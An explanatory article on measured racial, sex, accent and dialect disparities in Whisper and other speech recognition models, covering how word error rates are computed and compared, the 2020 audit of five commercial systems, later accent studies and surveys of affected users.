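# Racial, sex and dialect bias in Whisper and other large speech recognition models

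## How large speech recognition models work and how their errors are compared

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos, give commands to their phones and write up medical consultations. In recent years the field has moved towards speech foundation models, which are large models trained on very large amounts of speech that can handle many languages and tasks with little or no change. The best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 and anyone can download and run.

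These models make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. OpenAI warns in its *Model Card* for Whisper that performance is uneven across accents and dialects, and that error rates may also differ by gender, race and age. Researchers have measured such differences in many models but disagree about what the measurements mean. Some conclude that the models favour majority speakers. Others expect larger models and broader training data to close the gaps, and still others think the tests exaggerate the gaps or misidentify where they occur. Much of the dispute depends on how a model converts sound to words, and on how researchers count its errors and group its speakers.

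### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the software first computes a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each range of pitch is at each moment. In the original models, the spectrogram has 80 frequency bands, with finer detail at low pitches, as in human hearing. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so a full window has 3,000 columns.

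The spectrogram then goes into the encoder, which turns sound into internal representations. Two small layers first combine neighbouring columns and halve their number, leaving 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. The result passes through a stack of Transformer layers, the kind of neural network behind most modern language models. These layers adjust the representation of each position using all the others in the window, so the representation of a vowel can depend on the consonant that follows it, or on how the same person pronounced a word ten seconds earlier. The encoder outputs a list of numbers for each position and does not yet produce any text.

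The decoder turns the encoder's output into text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the encoder's output and the text it has already produced to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the simplest setting, the software adds the most probable token to the transcript and repeats the step until the decoder predicts an end marker. The first few tokens are instructions that set the language, the task (transcription, or translation into English) and whether to include time stamps. For a long recording, the software uses the predicted time stamps to decide how far to move the window, and it can give the decoder the text of the previous window as context.

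The decoder predicts each token partly from the preceding text, so it also learns which words tend to follow which. Radford and colleagues call it "an audio-conditional language model". If a sound could be either "test" or "tess", the preceding words "she told him the" make "test" much more probable, and the decoder usually chooses correctly. But it can also add words nobody spoke. During development, Whisper tended to add plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many transcripts on the web name the speaker. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without such names. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) attributes Whisper's hallucinations, meaning text that corresponds to nothing the speaker said, partly to the same general knowledge of language in the decoder. Such a decoder also favours word sequences that were common in its training transcripts, which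 could matter for any dialect whose grammar rarely appears in them.

### Training data and later versions

The original models learned from 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. Researchers call this weak supervision because nobody checked the transcripts to the standard of a purpose-made dataset. Mintlify's *Model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, divides the total into 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts, 126,000 hours of other languages with English translations, and 117,000 hours of other languages with transcripts in the language spoken. Radford and colleagues attribute the heavy skew towards English to their pipeline, which drew mainly on English-centric parts of the internet.

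OpenAI used automatic filters to try to remove transcripts produced by other ASR systems from this material, using clues such as text all in capitals or without commas. It also used a language detector to check that the audio and transcript were in the same language. If they differed, OpenAI dropped the pair, unless the transcript was in English, in which case it used the pair as a translation example. Radford and colleagues found that most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations was English speech with English captions that the detector had misclassified. That speech was therefore not used to train English transcription. The paper does not break this speech down by accent, so it is not known whether the detector misclassified some kinds of English more than others.

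Radford and colleagues published the number of hours of Whisper's training audio in each language, but nothing about the race, sex, age or dialect of the speakers. OpenAI may not have this information either, since web audio rarely comes with it. The European Open Source AI Index lists Whisper's data sources as not fully documented and its training code as undisclosed. Researchers who write that Whisper learned from relatively little speech by, for example, African Americans or Scots are reasonably inferring this from what is on the web, because nobody outside OpenAI has been able to count.

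Whisper comes in several sizes, from "tiny", with 39 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), to "large", with 1.55 billion. OpenAI has updated the large model more than once:

- **Large-v2** has the same design as the first large model. OpenAI trained it for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and added techniques that discourage a model from memorising its examples.
- **Large-v3** uses 128 frequency bands and a much larger dataset. According to OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* model card, this consists of 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours for which large-v2 produced the transcripts. OpenAI reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than with large-v2.
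- **Large-v3-turbo** is a cut-down large-v3. OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* model card gives the decoder 4 layers where large-v3 has 32, which makes it much faster at a small cost in quality.

Large-v2 transcribed four-fifths of the hours of audio used to train large-v3. Where it made mistakes on a group of speakers, large-v3 could have been trained to repeat them. How often this happened is unknown.

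OpenAI has since moved its paying customers to models that it does not release. Its July 2026 guide, *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*, directs developers to one new model for finished recordings and another for live speech, but advises them to keep the older Whisper service where they need ready-made subtitle files. OpenAI has disclosed less about the newer models than it did about Whisper. For GPT-4o Transcribe, the predecessor of GPT-Transcribe, Neowin's *OpenAI announces next generation audio models to power voice agents* mentions only "diverse and high-quality audio datasets".

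### Other systems in use in 2026

Whisper now has many competitors, some of which contain parts of it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. About a third of the open models in the ranking reuse Whisper's encoder or its architecture, so a weakness in that encoder could also appear in products with different names. Nearly all the open systems have some kind of encoder, and they differ most in how they turn its output into text.

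The simplest method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of time, a layer on top of the encoder picks either a token or a blank, and the software then merges repeated tokens and deletes the blanks. A CTC system has no separate decoder to predict the next word from the words before it. Transducers add a small decoder, which combines the sound with the tokens produced so far. Both methods are very fast.

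A newer family of models passes sound to a large language model (LLM) that has already learned from text. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes the usual way to build one. Developers train a speech encoder separately and then train a "projector", a small network that converts the encoder's output into the form in which the text model normally receives words. They also add a modest number of weights to adapt the text model to its new task. *MDM-ASR* (2026) gives Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral as examples, which build on the text models Qwen and Mistral. Srivastav and colleagues point out that the text model, which serves as the decoder, has the same basic architecture as Whisper's decoder and also writes one token at a time. Unlike Whisper's decoder, it learned from large collections of text beforehand and could work as a text model on its own.

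The table shows the four families with the error rates that Srivastav and colleagues report, averaged over eight sets of English recordings. The counts add up to more than the 74 open models because a few models use two methods.

| How the system produces text | Open models | Examples, with average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer decoder trained for speech | 32 | Cohere Transcribe 5.42%, Whisper large-v3 7.44% |
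| Pretrained text model as decoder | 12 | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B 5.52%, NVIDIA Canary Qwen 5.63%, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B 5.76% |
| Transducer | 8 | NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 6.05% |
| CTC | 26 | NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B 7.40% |

All four families remain in use. In September 2026, *FFASR* (2026), a test of recognition at a distance from the microphone, included all four, and IBM's Granite 5.0 TurboCTC returned to the encoder-only design because a text model takes up memory and slows transcription. A product's name does not always show which family it belongs to. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages, has a version called "LLM-ASR" after the shape of its decoder, but Srivastav and colleagues class it with the ordinary Transformer decoders. The leaderboard lists no architecture for closed commercial systems such as ElevenLabs Scribe.

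### Word error rate

Almost all research on bias in ASR rests on one measure. Word error rate (WER) compares the system's output with a reference transcript, which a person has usually written, and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose someone says "she told him the test was on Monday" and the system produces "she told him the tess on Monday today". The system has substituted "tess" for "test", deleted "was" and inserted "today". That makes 3 errors against a reference of 8 words, so the WER is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but don't add to the reference length. If a person says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes I will", the WER is 200%. *FFASR* reports rates above 100% on very noisy audio, where Whisper-type models hallucinate.

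WER gives every error the same weight, although most readers could correct "tess" themselves and might well be misled by "today". It also penalises differences that are not errors, such as "you're" for "you are", so researchers normalise both texts before comparing them. The normaliser that Radford and colleagues wrote for English removes punctuation and fillers such as "um", expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits. On several datasets it cut Whisper's WER by up to half. They caution that it may suit Whisper better than other systems because they developed it while looking at Whisper's output. The choice of normaliser also affects comparisons between groups, because one that handles one group's contractions but misses another's adds errors only for the second group.

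Researchers also have to decide how to combine many recordings into one figure. If one speaker contributes 900 words with 5% errors and another contributes 100 words with 50% errors, pooling all the words gives a WER of 9.5%, while averaging the two speakers' rates gives 27.5%. Either figure is defensible, but pooling gives talkative people more influence, while a single unusual speaker can affect an average more.

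A WER applies only to the recordings it was measured on. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 has an average WER of 5.83% on the short English clips of the Open ASR Leaderboard and 7.32% on its long recordings. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* reports a WER of 2.3% for the same model on another benchmark, AA-WER. Audiobooks are easier to transcribe than interviews, as is speech recorded in a quiet room rather than a kitchen. If two groups of speakers appear in different kinds of recording, part of the difference in their error rates comes from the recordings.

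### Absolute gap, relative gap and ratio

Researchers compare WERs between groups in several ways. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' rates in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference as a share of one of the two rates, and which rate is used varies between papers. If one group has a WER of 4% and another 12%, the relative gap is 200% of the lower rate or 67% of the higher one. The max/min ratio is the highest group's WER divided by the lowest group's, which is 3 in this example. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

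These measures can point in opposite directions. In the following invented example, a new model is better for everyone:

| | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap | Relative gap (share of A's rate) | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 200% | 3 |
| New model | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 300% | 4 |

The new model is fairer by the absolute gap but less fair by the ratio. Group A's error rate fell by half, from 4% to 2%, while group B's fell by a third, from 12% to 8%, so the gap narrowed from eight points to six but the ratio rose from 3 to 4. Someone who has to correct transcripts by hand will probably care more about the absolute gap, because it gives the number of extra wrong words in every hundred. The ratio better shows who benefits most from progress, but it becomes unstable when the best group's rate is close to zero, since a fall from 2% to 1% for that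 group alone doubles it.

The absolute gap and the ratio also disagree in real data. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested models on Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,500 voice commands that Meta released in 2024, recorded by 593 people in the United States who reported their own demographic details. The small version of Whisper had a WER of 8.5% for women and 15.3% for men, while the newer Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had 3.1% and 6.8%. The absolute gap is smaller for the newer model, 3.7 points instead of 6.8, but the ratio of men's WER to women's is higher, 2.18 instead of 1.79. Reporting only one of these measures could make the newer model look like either an improvement or a step back.

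When a study compares more than two groups, researchers often measure disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports this difference for 26 accents, along with the WER for each accent and the average across all of them. The difference depends on only two of the groups, and chance is more likely to produce an extreme value when a study has more groups and fewer speakers in each. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe alternatives that take every group into account, such as the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. They also warn that a small gap doesn't show that a system is fair if it does badly for everyone.

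*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a common rule in which researchers run a statistical test on the gap between groups and treat a model as fair if the gap is not significant. The rule guards against reading too much into noise, but a study with very few speakers will seldom find a significant gap, so it can make a model look fair simply because the test was poor.

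### What the group labels record

An ASR model receives only audio, so any information it has about a speaker's race or sex comes from their voice and choice of words. The labels in a fairness study come from the people who made the dataset, so it matters exactly what they recorded.

Race is usually self-reported. Speakers chose a category from a list, which in most of the American data is close to the one in the US census. These categories group people by identity and ancestry, not by how they talk. Some datasets record "sex" and others "gender", and many offer only the options male and female. Researchers mostly treat the two terms as interchangeable, although voice pitch depends largely on the body and speaking style partly on social habit. Lin and colleagues criticise the binary categories, and in particular software that infers gender from the voice, because they misclassify transgender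 and non-binary people. Most findings about "sex" in ASR therefore compare people listed as women with people listed as men and leave out everyone else.

Dialect and accent describe speech. A dialect differs from other varieties of a language in grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, while an accent differs only in pronunciation. A Scottish lawyer reading a standard English text aloud has an accent but uses no dialect grammar. Everybody has an accent, including newsreaders, but Lin and colleagues note that ASR research tends to treat the accents of dominant groups as "unaccented", which makes all other speech a deviation. Many tests also distinguish first-language speakers, who grew up with the language, from second-language speakers, who learned it later.

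Race and dialect overlap in the United States but are different things. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety that many African Americans speak and many do not, and some people who are not Black grew up with it. Speakers also shift between AAE and Mainstream US English, the prestige variety that many tests use for comparison, depending on whom they are talking to. A Black speaker may use no AAE grammar in a short voice command and a lot of it at a family dinner. A gap in error rates between racial groups could therefore come from dialect, but also from regional accent, age, microphone quality or the subject of conversation. A gap between dialects does not show that a model makes more errors for Black speakers of Mainstream US English.

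Many studies of AAE use the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of recorded interviews with African American speakers. Radford and colleagues used 231 of these interviews. CORAAL has no matching interviews with white speakers, so a study of racial gaps has to take its comparison group from another source.

### What "majority" can mean

The claim that speech models favour the majority has at least three possible meanings, and they do not always pick out the same people.

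In the most literal sense, the majority group is the largest one, which depends on which population is counted. White Americans are the largest racial group in the United States, but second-language speakers of English outnumber first-language speakers worldwide. Women slightly outnumber men in the American population, so a model that served men better there would favour a numerical minority.

More often, authors mean the socially dominant group, whose way of speaking schools, broadcasters and employers treat as correct. Lin and colleagues use "standard language ideology" to mean the belief that such a variety is proper and others, including AAE, are faulty. The dominant group can be small. Few people in Britain speak with Received Pronunciation, the accent long associated with the BBC and private schools.

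Engineers tend to compare other groups with the one that has the most training data. This comparison suggests that groups with less data have higher error rates because the model has learned less from their speech, and between languages the evidence for this is strong. Radford and colleagues found that the amount of training speech in a language predicted Whisper's accuracy in it well, with a squared correlation of 0.83 on logarithmic scales, and that word error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in data. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than their hours would predict, possibly because they are unlike the Indo-European languages that dominate the data. It seems reasonable to expect something similar among dialects of a single language, where accuracy might suffer both because a dialect has few hours of training speech and because it differs from the dialects with many. Researchers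 cannot repeat this analysis for English dialects in Whisper, because OpenAI has not published the training hours for each dialect.

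## The case that the models favour majority speakers

People who hold this view argue that speech recognition models make fewer errors on the socially dominant variety of a language because it also dominates the recordings and transcripts that developers collect for training. Lin and colleagues class this as "pre-existing bias", since it exists in society before engineers start work. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* adds that mainstream accents are over-represented in evaluation data as well as in training data.

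Evaluation data can lead developers to favour mainstream speakers without intending to, because they use it to decide which model is better. Suppose that 95% of the words in a benchmark come from mainstream speakers, for whom a model has a WER of 4%, and the other 5% come from speakers of another dialect, for whom it has a WER of 12%. The overall WER is 4.4%. A new version with 3.5% for the mainstream speakers and 16% for the others would have an overall WER of 4.1%. Its developers could report progress even though errors for the dialect speakers had risen by a third. Training has a similar effect, because the usual objective adds up the model's mistakes over all its examples and so gives the most weight to the most common kinds of speech.

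In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham (2025) define "conformation bias" as a tendency of systems optimised for majority data to do worse on minority varieties, and sometimes to widen the gap as they improve. Systems could do worse on minority varieties without the gap widening, and the evidence that they do worse is older than Whisper. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) lists earlier audits that found higher error rates for Black Americans than for white Americans, for stigmatised British accents than for favoured ones, and for Scottish speakers than for speakers from California and New Zealand.

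### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known audit, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested the speech recognition of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The 73 Black speakers came from three CORAAL sites: Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, in western New York. The 42 white speakers, from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, were recorded for Voices of California, a similar collection.

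The researchers extracted snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They used statistical matching to select snippets so that the two groups had a similar mix of speaker ages, genders and snippet lengths, which left 2,141 snippets for each group and 19.8 hours of audio in total. They also standardised the human transcripts, for example by changing "aks", which reflects how some AAE speakers pronounce the word, to "ask", because none of the systems would produce that spelling.

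Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was similar for every system. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. A transcript is of little use when the WER is above 50%, and the five-system average exceeded that level for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

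Men had higher error rates than women in both groups, but the gap was much larger among Black speakers (41% for men and 30% for women) than among white speakers (21% and 17%). Black women had a higher error rate than white men.

The median error rate also varied by place, from 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington to 20% in Rochester, which was close to Sacramento's 18% and Humboldt's 15%. To find out why, a linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites and counted the AAE features in their pronunciation and grammar. Dialect density is this count divided by the number of words, so a 13-word sentence with five features has a density of 0.38. Average density followed the same order as the error rates, at 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and snippets with more AAE features tended to have more errors.

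The Rochester result suggests that dialect mattered more than race itself. Black speakers who used few AAE features got transcripts about as accurate as those of white Californians. But there were only 13 speakers in Rochester, and Koenecke and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the result holds beyond their sample.

### The identical-phrase test

Commercial systems of the time generally had two parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, processed the sounds, and a language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to follow which. Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know which part produced the racial gap.

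The researchers first checked vocabulary, because a system cannot transcribe a word it does not have. They listed every word that appeared in each system's transcripts and measured how much of the interviews the list covered. Coverage was 98% to 99% for both Black and white speakers, so missing words could not explain the gap. Google's system, for example, had at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used.

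Next they looked at how predictable the speakers' sentences were. The standard measure is perplexity, which for a text of N words is:

perplexity = exp( −[log P(word 2) + log P(word 3) + … + log P(word N)] ÷ (N − 1) )

Here P is the probability that the language model gives to each word after seeing the words before it. Perplexity is roughly the number of reasonable continuations at each point, so a lower figure means the model predicts the text better. The companies did not publish their language models, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

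This was not because the language models handled AAE grammar well. AAE speakers can leave out the verb "be", as in "he a pastor", and GPT-2's perplexity for that phrase was 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But AAE grammar was rare in the interviews. The snippets that the linguist coded averaged 47 words, with 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar. The Black speakers also used fewer distinct words than the white speakers (5,651 compared with 6,280), and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict.

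Finally, the researchers compared 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Because the wording is the same, any difference in errors has to come from the sound, not the language model.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
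| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

These figures average 19.4% for Black speakers and 9.6% for white speakers. The ratio is 2.0, slightly higher than for the full snippets, but the absolute gap is 10 points instead of 16 because short, common phrases are easier to transcribe for both groups. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the racial gap arose mainly in the acoustic models, which handled AAE pronunciation, rhythm and intonation poorly. They thought the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data.

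The test supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. The researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so they could only infer a shortage of Black speech in it. The test is weak evidence about grammar, because it leaves out any phrase that only the AAE speakers used. It also cannot separate the effect of a speaker's voice from that of the recording, which matters because the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape.

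Some of the gap could also be regional, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the east of the country. Koenecke and colleagues reply that errors rose with dialect density, and that Sacramento and Humboldt had similar error rates although they are very different places. A comparison of groups from the same region would be more convincing. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites an earlier study that made this comparison in the Pacific Northwest and found the lowest error rates for white speakers, followed by speakers of AAE, Yakama English (a Native American variety) and Chicano English.

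This diagnosis is hard to apply to Whisper because OpenAI trained its encoder and decoder together, and the decoder uses both the sound and the preceding words. If Whisper gets an AAE pronunciation wrong, the encoder may have represented the sound badly, or the decoder may have interpreted an ambiguous sound as part of a phrase that is more common in Mainstream US English. An identical-phrase test would still show whether the gap depends on sound, but not which part of the model to fix.

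### Race and ethnicity in later models

The 2020 systems are long out of date, so this view needs evidence from newer models. In a 2024 study, Harris and colleagues tested Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on Mainstream US English, AAE, Chicano English (a variety that developed in Mexican American communities) and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are self-supervised, which means they learn first from large amounts of untranscribed audio and then from a smaller amount of transcribed audio. Liang and Wassink describe the study's result as an intersectional bias, in which dialect and gender act in combination. Koenecke and colleagues' data show a similar pattern, with a racial gap of 20 points among men and 13 among women. The average error rate for a dialect can therefore be a poor guide to the rate for either men or women.

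Spanglish may also be a special case. Whisper's decoder starts from an instruction that names one language for the whole audio window, so it is not designed for speakers who switch languages mid-sentence. Errors on such speech could have little to do with accent.

Self-supervised learning, which uses untranscribed audio, does not seem to have solved the problem for AAE, as the title of *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) indicates. It reduces the need for transcripts, which are scarce for most dialects, but the model can still learn only from the speech its developers collect.

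For *FaiST*, Jahan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of conversational speech from podcasts and online interviews in which speakers identified themselves as African American or Asian American, and marked when each speaker did so. They report racial bias in eighteen ASR systems, which makes it unlikely that the earlier findings came from the peculiarities of a few products.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The white speakers in the comparison come from another collection, VoxCeleb, a set of celebrity interviews, and Jahan and colleagues found their demographic labels online. Celebrities have more practice at public speaking than most podcast guests and may have had better microphones. The topics probably differ too, because people who mention their own ethnicity in an interview are often talking about family or migration, with names and places that are hard to transcribe.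 Koenecke and colleagues' study has the same weakness as FaiST because it also combined two collections.

### First-language and second-language accents

The evidence on accents has fewer problems of this kind, because some collections ask people from many countries to read the same text. Graham and Roll's *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* (2024) reports that Whisper was more accurate overall for native accents of English than for non-native ones. It was about equally accurate for American and Canadian accents, and more accurate for American accents than for British and Australian ones. Errors also varied with the speaker's sex, proficiency in English and type of first language. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating OpenAI’s Whisper ASR* (2023), sorted the speakers into ten clusters by these traits. Whisper did better on read speech than on conversation, so studies that use only reading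 probably overstate its accuracy.

The same two researchers later tested ten models from the Whisper, NVIDIA Canary and Microsoft Phi-4 families on more than 300 varieties of English. Their clearest comparison uses the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same paragraph. The large version of Whisper had a WER of 0.9% for first-language speakers and 4.2% for second-language speakers. The corresponding rates were 0.8% and 4.0% for Canary-1B, and 1.1% and 5.0% for Phi-4. Since everyone read the same words, differences in vocabulary, grammar and subject cannot explain these gaps. The gaps are small, at three to four words in a hundred, but the error rates for second-language speakers are four to five times those for first-language speakers.

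Roll and Graham also found much higher error rates in two collections of speech by learners of English. Whisper large had 13.9% on recordings from formal assessments and 12.8% on an online practice platform. These figures are not directly comparable with those for first-language speakers, who were mostly reading aloud in good conditions. Nervous candidates in an oral exam hesitate and restart sentences, and native speakers in the same position would probably also have higher error rates. In Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers record at home, first-language and second-language speakers had nearly identical error rates with most of the models they tested. Roll and Graham suggest that variation in the recordings may hide the usual difference, but differences between the collections may instead explain part of the gap found elsewhere.

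Among second-language speakers, Canary-1B had an average WER of about 10% for people whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, compared with about 5.5% for speakers of stress-accent languages. In a tonal language, pitch distinguishes one word from another, and Roll and Graham suggest that speakers may carry some of its pitch patterns into English. Their figure has 21 entries for tonal languages, 79 for stress-accent languages and only five for native English, so the native baseline is the least certain part of the comparison. Tonal languages also tend to be unrelated to English and to differ from it in many other ways, so it is hard to attribute the gap to pitch alone.

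Dividing speakers into first-language and second-language groups leaves out the hundreds of millions of people who grew up with English outside the countries that dominate its media. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), which includes many such speakers, found considerable drops in accuracy for some varieties, including Jamaican, Nigerian, Kenyan and Indonesian English. Whisper and an unnamed commercial system were more consistent across accents than wav2vec 2.0. The authors think this may be because those two systems were trained on more, and more varied, English.

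More recent figures come from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, which tested models on Common Voice recordings grouped by accent. Whisper large-v3 had these error rates:

| Accent | WER |
|---|---|
| Canada | 3.6% |
| Australia | 5.2% |
| United States | 7.5% |
| England | 7.7% |
| African | 13.0% |
| Indian | 19.0% |

The gap between the bottom two rows and the rest is what we would expect if the models favour majority speakers. The order of the top four fits less well, because Canadians and Australians had lower error rates than Americans, who presumably supplied far more of the training audio. Graham and Roll found that American accents were recognised better than Australian ones, so the order within this group seems to depend on the recordings. The American label may also cover a broad mix of people, including speakers of AAE.

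### Dialects of other languages

If the argument is right, it should hold for any language with a standard form. Arabic is one test, since people write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but speak very different dialects at home. German is another, since a speaker from rural Switzerland or Bavaria may use words and sounds that seldom appear in national media.

Researchers have found differences between regional accents in several languages, including Brazilian Portuguese and Dutch, but most work on bias in ASR still concerns English. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) examines Spanish, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) start from the general finding that current systems recognise "typical" speech very well but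 are less accurate on speech that departs from it.

Tests in other languages also face a spelling problem that is less serious in English. Many dialects have no agreed spelling, so two careful people can write the same sentence differently. A model trained on standard text may turn a dialect sentence into its standard equivalent, and WER would count every changed word as an error even though a reader might find the result useful. A high WER for such a dialect can therefore mean that the model failed to recognise the speech or that it wrote the words differently. A comparison with the standard variety, which has fixed spelling, will tend to overstate the gap unless the researchers allow for this.

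### What misrecognition does to users

WER doesn't measure how people respond to errors. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks, in short videos and questionnaires. Twenty-eight said they changed the way they spoke to get better results, some by speaking more clearly and avoiding slang, and 23 reported frustration when errors occurred. Nine said the technology was not designed for accents or slang, while five attributed errors to the way they had spoken.

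Opinions about race were more divided than the paper's title suggests. Of the 28 people who changed their speech, 15 agreed that they had to do so because the technology did not understand people from their racial group, and eight strongly disagreed. When errors happened, six of the 30 participants thought of their race and six thought of the region they came from.

Mengesha and colleagues chose participants who already believed that errors occurred because of how they spoke. The study is therefore good evidence of what the experience is like for such people, but not of how many African Americans share it. It also had no white participants, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the problems, such as a phone calling the wrong contact, may be just as common for everyone.

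Between July 2023 and August 2025, Liang and Wassink carried out a larger study of 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Most were African American, Creole, Caribbean or Native American, and all said they spoke under-represented dialects. When asked about their difficulties with voice technology, 53.5% chose cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. When a system failed, 83% repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58% changed how they spoke or switched to another variety, and a participant on the Gulf Coast described putting on "my white voice" for Siri.

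Many participants believed that developers had not built the technology for people like them, yet still blamed themselves when it failed. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Half of all participants, including 20 of the 25 in Tucson, said that one of their responses to failure was to stop using the technology. The question was about what people do when a system does not understand them, so some may have meant that they gave up on that occasion, not for good. Three-quarters were still willing to provide voice recordings to help improve the systems.

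Like the diary study, this survey has no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to their phones. It also did not measure error rates, so it cannot show whether the people who felt most excluded had the worst transcripts. An experiment can deal with some of these problems. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Because the assignment was random, differences in how people felt afterwards are not simply differences in what they expected. Geoff Kaufman, one of the researchers, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* that being misunderstood "can have effects on self-esteem or your sense of belonging".

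In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) later examined what an assistant could say after an error. Their suggestions include shifting blame from the user, showing cultural sensitivity and occasionally affirming the user's identity. This might help with the self-blame that Liang and Wassink describe, but the user would still have to repeat the request.

All these studies concern voice assistants, where the speaker notices the error and can try again. Trying again matters when people need health information, which the older Black adults in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* used a voice assistant to find. The title comes from one participant's description of talking to it. In other uses, the speaker never sees the transcript. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that commercial ASR was less accurate for second-language speakers in automatically scored job interviews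 and made more errors on accented speech in medical dictation. Errors in dictation can include the wrong drug or dose. Koenecke and colleagues raise the same concern about court transcripts. A job candidate cannot correct a transcript that only the employer's software processes, so an accuracy gap of a few points could do more damage there than a larger gap in a voice assistant.

### Which groups the evidence covers

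The models do not always favour white speakers over minority groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that Whisper large-v3 made fewer errors on the Fair-Speech voice commands for Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander speakers than for white speakers.

Defenders of the view can reply that it is about how people speak, not their census category. Many Asian Americans grew up speaking Mainstream US English, and the label "Hispanic" includes people who speak no Spanish. There is no reason to expect a model to make more errors on their speech than on a white neighbour's. This reply is reasonable and fits the finding that Black speakers in Rochester, who used few AAE features, had error rates close to those of white Californians. But it narrows the claim, so someone who accepts it cannot say that ASR is worse for racial minorities in general, or treat a test of AAE as evidence about Asian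 Americans.

The evidence of racial bias is strongest for African Americans, especially those whose speech has many features of AAE. Even on Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest error rate with Whisper large-v3, though it was only slightly above that of white speakers. The evidence for Chicano English and Native American varieties points the same way but comes from far fewer studies. For Asian Americans the results conflict: FaiST, which includes them, reports racial bias, but they were the best-served group on Fair-Speech. FaiST uses long conversations, while Fair-Speech uses short commands.

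On accent, several independent speech datasets show higher error rates for many second-language speakers and for people from parts of Africa, India and the Caribbean. "Majority" here can only mean the socially dominant group or the one with the most training data. Sex does not fit the pattern in the same way, because the systems made fewer errors on women's speech than on men's in Koenecke and colleagues' data. It would be odd to describe men as the group with less social standing.

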